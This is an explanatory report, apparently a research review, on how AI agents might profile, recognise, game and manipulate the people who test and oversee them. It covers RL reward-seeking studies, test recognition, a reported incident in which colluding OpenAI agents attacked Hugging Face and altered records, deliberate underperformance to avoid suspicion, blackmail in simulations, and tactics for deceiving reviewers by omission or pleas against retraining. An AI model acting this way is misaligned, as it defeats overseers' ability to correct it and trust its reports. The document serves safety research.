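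Disguising the reviewers' writing style only partly hid their identities. Six researchers had contributed reviews of their own, and a model rewrote these to hide each author's style. In two other tests of the rewritten reviews, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. Much of what identifies a writer is content, such as a habit of raising the same technical point, and a paraphrase has to keep that content.

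Most messages inside a company carry a name, so these findings matter mainly where a developer relies on anonymity, as in a confidential report about a model's behaviour, a blind assessment or a staff survey. An agent there might have the staff directory as its list of candidates and years of chat as writing samples, which should make identification easier than it was in these experiments, although neither group tested a workplace. Even an agent with no access to company files could identify safety researchers who publish a lot, because the model may have learned about them in training. The same agent would have little chance of identifying a new employee who has written little in public until it could read the company's chat.

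Familiarity also helps a model imitate people. Desai and colleagues took 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 had rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments. They gave the model only a username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. For 74 of the accounts, the model later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. The researchers didn't test whether the imitations would fool a person, and whether personal knowledge makes an agent more persuasive is a separate question.

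### Recognising a test, and the tester

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. This includes knowing that it is a language model from a particular company, and whether it is being trained, being tested or working for a user. The term does not imply consciousness. An agent needs some situational awareness to do its job, because deleting a database is harmless in a practice environment but disastrous in the live one.

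Overseers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave at work, and the prediction fails if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. The translations of Claude's internal activity that Graves described suggest that a model may also suspect a test without saying so, in which case overseers who count only stated suspicions would underestimate how often it suspects one.

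But a model that suspected a test in every conversation would be right in every test without being able to tell tests from ordinary work. To measure whether a model recognises tests, researchers have to mix them with ordinary work and count the false alarms too.

An agent might recognize a test from its text. Safety teams may ask a model to write the emails and documents of an invented company, and current models are very good at identifying AI-written text when asked. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts that came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI models. An agent could in principle notice that an angry customer's email reads like Claude's writing, but this would be very weak evidence of a test in a company where agents write many of the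 real messages. The models in the experiments were also answering a direct question about authorship, so the results don't establish that an agent busy with a task would notice.

A test can also reveal who is running it, sometimes through carelessness. In an early run, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quoted the account holder's email address when naming the author of a text that person had written. This took little skill at recognizing style, because the software had given the model the address. They then ran nearly all their experiments through a plain programming interface that passed no account details. A safety team could make the same mistake by running a carefully disguised test from a tester's own account.

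An agent might recognise a tester's prose even when its surroundings offer no clues. Six researchers contributed their reviews, and Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior, compared with 23% of those by the other four. A prominent safety researcher who writes test scenarios by hand may be similarly recognisable. But many test prompts are short, and short texts are harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

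A model can behave differently in two settings without recognising either as a test. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written each of 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer on 323 through Claude Code and on 14 through the plain interface. The question was the same, and the researchers were not testing the model's honesty or loyalty in either case. A developer that checks whether a model will help to identify anonymous people should therefore run that check in the software its staff use.

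### A useful colleague and a list of lenient reviewers

Some knowledge of an overseer makes an agent better at its job. Suppose an agent reads a reviewer's past comments, finds that she always asks about failed tests, and starts listing them first in its reports. It has profiled her, meaning that it has worked out her habits from data about her, and it has gone through all four steps from access to use. She gets a clearer report and can reject a bad change sooner.

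Researchers who study how people work with machines have long wanted agents to understand the people they work with. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites a paper by Gary Klein and colleagues, more than twenty years old, which holds that an agent must model these people's behaviour and beliefs and watch what they do to work out their intentions. Hochstein, who writes about failures in software systems, thinks Anthropic's agents fall short of this. He quotes an engineer in the company's workforce study who complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency. A developer that fixes this will have agents that know their overseers better, so it can't sensibly forbid all profiling of overseers.

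Suppose an agent stores notes on which reviewers are lenient. It could have done so innocently, because someone told it to get changes approved quickly and it kept a record of what worked. A manager might want such a list to retrain the lenient reviewers or share out the work, but the agent whose changes they review has no such use for it. Knowing who is lenient helps the agent get a change approved regardless of its quality, whereas knowing that a reviewer wants to see failed tests helps the agent give her what she needs to judge the change.

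The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the notes alone. A note that says "She reads only the first paragraph" could lead an agent to put a failed test in that paragraph or to put it anywhere else. A developer would learn more by giving an agent the same faulty change several times and varying only the reviewer. If the agent reports the fault to the strict reviewer but not to the lenient one, it is using what it knows about them against the review, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

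Stored notes add a risk of their own, because they outlast the session in which the agent wrote them and other agents may read them. Overseers can also find these notes, but deleting them achieves little if the agent can still read the review history and infer the same things again. Limits on staff data would therefore have to cover the history too. Ordinary privacy rules might not help much, because a reviewer's approval rate looks like routine work information, and few people would think to protect it as they would a medical record.

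### Whether it has happened

No public evidence shows an agent profiling its developer's safety staff outside a simulation. When Claude tried to blackmail an executive in a laboratory scenario, it used information about that particular person, but Anthropic had invented the executive. The agents in the workforce study read real colleagues' messages because their users asked for summaries and reminders, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents profiled the people who test them.

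This is only mildly reassuring, since developers publish little about what their agents read, and even a complete log would miss an inference that an agent never wrote down. But some of what agents read and record is easy to check. A developer with good records could search its agents' stored notes for the names of safety staff, and its access logs for agents that opened test plans when no task required it. Outsiders would learn something even from a search that found nothing, provided the developer published the result and said how many agents and which files it covered.

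## Why training can teach a model to attend to whoever judges it

Ordinary training could give an agent a reason to keep track of how its reviewers behave. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program or answering a question. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

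Training adjusts the model based only on the score its output receives. If the grader is a set of tests, code that passes them earns the reward even if it is incorrect in ways the tests don't catch. This does no harm while the score matches what the developer wants. When it doesn't match, the model scores better by producing what the grader will accept, so training favours anything that helps the model predict the grader.

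### A worked example

Suppose a model can do a task in two ways. Honest work passes the grader 60% of the time. Work shaped to the grader's habits, for instance by handling only the cases the grader usually checks, passes 75% of the time. At first, the model shapes its work this way in 10% of attempts and works honestly in the rest. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each way of working grows in proportion to its pass rate, so the ratio of shaped to honest work rises by a quarter every round (75 ÷ 60 = 1.25). Shaped work makes up 12% of attempts after one round, 51% after ten and 91% after twenty. Even if it had started at 1%, it would make up more than half of attempts after 21 rounds.

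Now suppose that all the honest work that passes is correct, but that only 50% of shaped work is correct and the grader passes another 25% by mistake. Over the twenty rounds, the average score rises from 61.5% to about 74%, while the share of correct work falls from 59% to about 51%. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. If the grader caught the mistakes, it would pass only 50% of shaped work, and the same process would remove shaped work instead.

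Biologists use this arithmetic to describe natural selection. In the simplest form of the Price equation, the change in how common a trait is equals its covariance with success divided by average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small artificial model whose training rewarded only the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common although training didn't reward it, and a trait that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that the model never displayed couldn't spread. Training might therefore spread a confident tone, for example, just because good answers often have one.

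A similar equation works on real language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour's frequency will change during reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. Beam's developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then predicted the gains in 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The developers could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

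### When people gave the scores

The grader in these equations could also be a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. The reward model then scores the first model's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models better at their work or only more convincing.

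The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests like those people tended to write. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' work from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

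Approval rose by 14 percentage points for programs and by 6 or 9 points for answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at catching errors. They approved 30% of wrong programs before the training and 48% afterwards. For wrong answers, approval rose from 47% to 70% with a reward model built from the public's votes on chatbots. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

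Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and they had never encountered these evaluators. They learned from an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and what worked on it also worked on people. This is the best evidence that a habit learned from a grader can carry over to humans. However, the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were working under time pressure. A reviewer with a whole day for one change would presumably miss less.

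The model also had no information about its evaluators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model has some information about the person rating it. The researchers trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge. Users whose background suggested they were easily led rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to act on it, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

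Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the model learned to encourage those users and to advise everyone else properly. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before the training. Williams and colleagues tried remedies that only partly worked. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

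Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are safer than users in this respect, because a model usually doesn't know which rater will score it and can only learn what works on raters in general. An agent inside a company often does know who will review its work. If the developer also used staff approvals as a training reward, it would recreate the conditions of this experiment with its staff as the users. Without that reward, the agent might still know its reviewers, but training would give it no direct reason to treat them differently.

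### Seeking the score itself

Training can give a model habits that score well even if the model has no representation of a grader. Reward-seeking means using some representation of what the grader rewards to try to get a high score, whatever users or developers want. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

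In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. If the copies behaved differently, the difference would show whose preference the model followed.

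The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. Late in training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they had said it rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

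A model might value honesty and task completion for other reasons, so Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew over the training run. The balance changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. In two of the four main tests, the growth in the grader's influence was small and the evidence was mixed.

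The effect also varies between models. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b followed the grader much more closely, and the average gap between copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and nobody has established which difference between o3 and Olmo 3 explains the different results.

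One possible reason is the variety of the training. Working out what the current grader checks helps with nearly every kind of task, while a trick that satisfies one grader helps with only one kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training was diverse enough. Developers are unlikely to give up varied training to avoid this, because it makes models more capable.

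*Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, calls it "far from certain" that motives of this type will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting as one option for developers. The training instructions openly permit a shortcut, so a model that takes it isn't learning to disobey. Reinforcement learning can also spread good conduct. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements well beyond the areas trained.

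A safety test may not show whether training has taught a model to behave well or to seek reward. In some of the cases Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the model recognised their experiment as a test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together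 to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be completed properly because the test had faults its developers hadn't noticed. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents also tried to alter records of what they had done. As METR understands it, the scorer never checked for cheating in the way they feared, so they were trying to get past a check they had only imagined.

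In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says she had not expected the agents to think about the scorer so "obsessively" or so thoroughly. This fits reward-seeking well, although the investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the material. It doesn't establish the cause, because nobody has published a comparison with the same models given less reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how common the behaviour is among agents doing ordinary work, because the investigators studied agents that had joined in, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

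### From a scoring program to a person

The agents' target was a program that scores tests. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigators searched for such cases, and a typical example of the worst they found was an agent that proposed a malicious code change with a misleading description. A reviewer might have seen that description, but such deception was rare during a week of intense effort against the scorer. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the whole operation, so agents thinking that far ahead would have had a motive to deceive them.

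Other evidence suggests that models distinguish between graders and people. Schoen, who worked on the experiments with o3, agrees that the grader in models' reasoning isn't an actual person and adds that it doesn't seem to be some other human authority either. In those experiments, the late model sided with the grader against both OpenAI's leadership and its users. A model like that has little reason to study a safety researcher whose opinion doesn't affect its score. It also has little reason to respect that researcher's wishes, which is a different problem for oversight from profiling or manipulation.

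The distinction is weakest where a person's judgement resembles a grade. A reviewer who accepts or rejects an agent's change does much the same job as the tests that scored thousands of similar changes in training. Habits learned from those tests could carry over to the reviewer, as they did to the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model at work as a grader. They cite a case from Anthropic's own documentation in which a Claude Mythos model deliberately submitted a worse answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It is unclear who "anyone" was, but the model had considered how its work would look to an observer as well as how a program would score it.

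Even then, an agent that wants a good score on the task at hand has a reason to make today's change look finished, but hardly any reason to collect details about a reviewer for use next month or to weaken a team that might one day shut it down. Wanting a good score can even make an agent easier to manage. The late o3 model, for example, mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. But such honesty lasts only while the agent expects a grader to reward it, and an agent working inside a company will do many things that no one scores.

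A model might instead seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining that would change that goal. It would then have a reason to learn about the people who decide whether to retrain it, even if they never grade it. Højmark and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish this from wanting the score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a more ambitious motive could also replace the simpler one over long periods of work, and that a single agent might spread the new goal to others through shared memory. This is speculation, and neither the o3 experiments nor the July incident demonstrates it.

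A developer could directly test part of whether attention to graders carries over to people. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of users and company leadership, and with the law, but never with those of a reviewer who approves the model's work. A developer could use the same method to teach two copies of an agent opposite things about what their code reviewers like, with automated tests that reward the reverse in each case. If each copy wrote the code its reviewers liked, the agent would be following their tastes even when that lowered its score. If each copy wrote the code the tests rewarded, a reviewer's habits would matter less to the agent than the extensive records of those habits might suggest.

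## Ways an agent could influence an overseer

Knowing a reviewer's habits helps an agent only if the agent can change her decisions. Influence, the broadest term for this, covers anything an agent does that leads an overseer to believe or decide something different, whether or not the agent intended that result.

Persuasion is narrower than influence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) repeats a standard social science definition of persuasion as intentional, non-coercive, and conveyed through symbols, usually words. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief.

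Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it by its method, as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion is never manipulation under this definition, because it offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them.

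*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) defines a manipulation attack as an attempt by a misaligned system to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the system and harm those employees or their company. This definition depends on the system's purpose and not its method, so a sound argument can be an attack. This matters for monitoring, because a monitor can look for dishonest methods in the text of a message but can't read the purpose there.

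### Incentives, persuasion and deception

Dassanayake and colleagues sort the methods into three groups, each divided in two. Incentives change which actions benefit an employee, persuasion changes what the employee thinks or values, and deception gives the employee a false belief. The examples in this table are invented.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Offers a reward | An agent offers to finish a reviewer's overdue analysis tonight if she approves its request for more computing time. |
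| Coercion | Threatens a cost | An agent hints that it will tell a reviewer's manager about his missed deadlines unless he approves a change. |
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that seem valid | An agent shows how many hours it lost waiting for approvals and asks for standing permission. |
| Non-rational persuasion | Exploits a social, emotional or cognitive bias | An agent tells a nervous new reviewer that everyone else on the team approves changes like this one. |
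| Explicit deception | States something false | An agent reports that a test passed when it failed. |
| Implicit deception | Leaves out contrary evidence | An agent lists the tests that passed and doesn't mention the one that failed. |

Real attempts would often combine these methods. For example, if the rest of the team doesn't actually approve such changes, the remark to the new reviewer is also explicit deception.

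The paper uses this taxonomy in an argument with three premises: a misaligned system working inside an AI company would probably attempt manipulation, the attempt would probably succeed unless the company had added defences against it, and success could be catastrophic. Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety case for internal deployment should address manipulation separately. The argument doesn't assume that any current model is misaligned, only that one might be.

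### Whether an agent would try

The case for the first premise is partly strategic. A misaligned system might seek wider permissions, or a copy of its weights (the model's numerical parameters) on a server outside the company. Computer security restricts both, and people are often its weakest part. Staff at every level also talk to the system, so there are many people it could try to influence.

The rest of the case comes from behaviour in tests. Dassanayake and colleagues cite models that hid their aims during training, a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in simulations, and experiments by Williams and colleagues in which chatbots misled only easily influenced users.

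The strategic argument shows that manipulation would be useful to a misaligned agent. Whether the agent would choose it depends on its goals and its other options. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely tried to deceive people, but they could get what they wanted by technical means. An agent that wanted to avoid retraining would have more reason to manipulate people.

Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of changing people's minds, such as winning their support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, which included appeals to fear and guilt and false urgency. The figure rose to 30.3% when the researchers told it to use such tactics. The model therefore sometimes manipulated people without being told to, but the researchers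 had supplied its goal, so the study doesn't show whether a model would develop such a goal by itself. That is plausible for a model with long-term aims, but much less plausible for one that aims only for a good score on its current task.

### Experiments on persuasion

For the second premise, Dassanayake and colleagues cite an early version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025). In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the others chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

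Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, at 45.7% against 35.4%. People working alone got 70% of questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with humans. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, it fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with humans. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

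Decisions about oversight are often matters of judgement, so experiments on political opinion may be a closer match than quiz questions, which have correct answers that the quiz taker may half remember. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6.

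In the same experiments, the researchers tested personalisation by giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions training them on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. An agent might therefore gain little in an argument from having studied its overseers' personalities. However, the researchers didn't give models the kind of knowledge that a code-review history contains. For example, knowing that a reviewer never opens the test files helps an agent avoid having to argue at all.

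In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Debaters who returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment on real donations to a charity, AI raised about 15 pence more from each £1 bonus than the fundraisers did.

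The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The persuasiveness of a group of persuaders depended closely on how many claims they made, whether or not the claims were true. People who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that someone had lied to them.

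Manipulative tactics don't reliably make an AI more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini or read a set of one-sided cards. On policy, Gemini changed minds more often than the cards did, but it did no better when told to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while maligning another group was associated with more. Gemini had its largest effect on investment choices and its smallest on choices about food supplements.

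*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the results of earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders varied widely, and that each study's context explained much of the variation. These results are therefore hard to apply to an AI company.

### What carries over to safety staff

Most people in these experiments were unfamiliar with the system and had little at stake. A safety researcher knows that she is dealing with an AI model, understands how it works, may have used it every day for months, and can ask a colleague.

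Knowing that an argument comes from an AI model probably protects an overseer less than one would expect. Hackenburg et al. (2026) note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites studies in which such labels did reduce trust, but people can distrust a source and still act on what it tells them. Eder et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that people who noticed an AI system's attempts to influence them showed little extra resistance.

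Expertise looks more useful. In the experiment by Eder et al., participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly were persuaded less, although the researchers treat this exploratory finding with caution. In the contest with debaters and others, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A safety researcher knows a great deal about AI, but an agent that has worked on a piece of software for a week may have more information about it than she does, and her decision may depend on that information.

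Months of experience with an agent could make an overseer warier or more trusting. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's persuasiveness fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' stayed level. The fall came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests people were learning to discount it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what that learning depends on. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. Over the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. On the fifth, which the student was unsure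 about, the model disagreed with the student.

Among students whose adviser had always been right, 95% changed to its answer, and 96% did so when that answer was false. Even when the adviser had been wrong all four times, 61% switched to its answer, though the students were so unsure that about 40% might have switched by chance. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People who received no feedback followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had learned nothing useful about which to trust.

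This is the most relevant result for long-term overseers, because they get feedback on some of an agent's work and hardly any on the rest. Faulty code may crash within the hour, but if an agent advises that a safety test is unnecessary, nobody may ever find out whether it was right. A researcher who has seen an agent fix hundreds of bugs could reasonably start to trust it on questions where it has no track record. Jones and colleagues used similar questions throughout, so whether trust spreads this way remains untested. Their students also struggled to tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them, which matters a great deal when investigating an agent.

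None of these experiments included help from colleagues, and both Liu et al. and Jones et al. told participants not to look anything up. An overseer's best protection is probably to ask someone who hasn't heard the agent's case. This works less well if that person just asks another copy of the same agent.

In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether a frontier model could pursue a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic setting. They proposed giving an employee a normal task and an AI assistant that has a secret task, which it can complete only if the employee does something that ought to look suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues mention persuading human auditors as a risk in the 2026 study but didn't recruit any auditors. Using AI models to play the employees would be cheaper, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggests that one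 such test, in which a model tries to persuade another model to give it money, overstates how easily people give in.

The evidence for the second premise therefore doesn't show that success is likely. But an agent that can try many people doesn't need a high chance of success with any one of them. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, a 20% chance of prompting a report that ends the whole effort, and otherwise no effect. The agent then succeeds before anyone reports it in one case out of five (5 ÷ 25). If only 1% of attempts prompt a report, it succeeds in five cases out of six. These figures are made up, but they illustrate why the dangerous methods may be the ones that look like ordinary help, since people are less likely to report a well-argued request than a bribe.

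### What a success could lead to

Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways in which manipulation could lead to disaster. In one, a single employee does something drastic for the system, such as copying its weights to an outside server. In the other, the system gradually persuades a team, over many conversations, to see safety precautions as obstacles to progress and to give it more and more access. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a capable system, once free of the company's control, could copy itself across the internet, gather resources, and turn to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

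Each step depends on further conditions. The drastic act requires an employee who can perform it alone, and a company that allows this is equally exposed to an employee who is bribed or disgruntled. After an escape, the outcome depends on abilities other than persuasion.

The gradual route is harder to block because colleagues would not question any single step. How long persuasion lasts matters most here. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so one conversation is unlikely to change anyone's mind permanently. But staff talk to agents every day, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

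The premise is only that successful influence could be catastrophic, which is easy to accept. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that with stakes this high, even modest probabilities deserve serious attention. That is a good reason to run the missing experiments, but it does little to help a developer decide how much to spend on this danger rather than a more familiar one, such as agents that tamper with logs.

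### An honest case for more access

Suppose an agent asks for permission to start experiments without waiting for approval. It presents accurate evidence that it spent 40 hours waiting last month, that reviewers changed none of its requests, and that two other teams already let their agents do this. For Akbulut and colleagues, this is rational persuasion and does not wrong the reviewer. For Dassanayake and colleagues, whether the message is acceptable depends on why the agent wants the access, and a misaligned agent could send exactly the same message. They acknowledge that a monitor would find such a message very hard to flag, because developers want clear, well-supported reasoning from an agent.

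The reviewer can decide without knowing which sort of agent wrote to her. The agent's figures show what the company would gain from the access. She also needs to ask what the agent could do with the access if something were wrong with the agent, and the 40 hours don't help her answer that. True facts chosen by the agent don't necessarily give a fair picture, because an agent that has read a year of records can pick out the few that favour its request. The experiments with debaters also suggest that a long list of claims sways people by its length.

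Refusing to listen to the agent is also a risk, because it may be right that the approval step catches nothing. *Train Yourself as an LLM* found that people who had learned how language models work by playing the part of one became harder for an AI system to persuade, whether its appeals were legitimate or manipulative. An overseer with the same resistance might ignore an agent's correct warning about a fault.

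### A fact left out

An agent deceives a reviewer by omission when it leaves out a fact it knows because that fact would have changed her decision. Omission alone isn't deception, since every summary leaves things out. Logs can show that the agent read the result of a failed test, and the reviewer can say what she would have done had she known about it. The agent's reason for leaving it out is much harder to establish, because the wording may be the same whether the omission was careless or deliberate.

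Monitors also do badly here. A monitor that reads only the conversation has to notice that information is missing, which Dassanayake and colleagues consider very difficult unless the monitor itself has that information.

A developer could test whether an agent omits facts selectively by giving it a hundred changes to summarise, each with one minor but relevant fact. Half of these facts would favour approval and half would count against it. An agent that leaves facts out only to be brief should drop both kinds about equally often. If it mostly drops the unfavourable ones, it is steering its reviewers towards approval, even if it picked up the habit in training and has no plan to influence them.

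### A plea for the agent's own welfare

An agent might write that monitoring distresses it, or beg a researcher not to let the company retrain it. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine employees who advocate for the system in good faith because they have come to believe that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) and that it needs more freedom than the safeguards allow. The paper takes no position on whether such a belief could be correct.

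The plea is poor evidence that the agent feels anything, because a model trained on human writing can produce it either way. But a company that taught its staff to ignore all such pleas might never find out if one of its systems did have interests. An overseer can take that possibility seriously and still keep the monitor running. The company could pass the plea to people who study whether AI systems have interests and who have no say over the agent's permissions, which would keep that question separate from decisions about oversight.

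### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes how Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, was sentient. Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years and belonged to its Responsible AI organisation. He had begun testing LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to see whether it used discriminatory or hateful language.

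While discussing religion with LaMDA, Lemoine noticed the chatbot referring to its rights and personhood, and he pressed it further. He had always thought that one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires robots to protect themselves unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, made them slaves. LaMDA asked him whether a butler was a slave. He replied that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA answered that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine told Tiku that LaMDA's apparent awareness of its own needs was what "led me down the rabbit hole".

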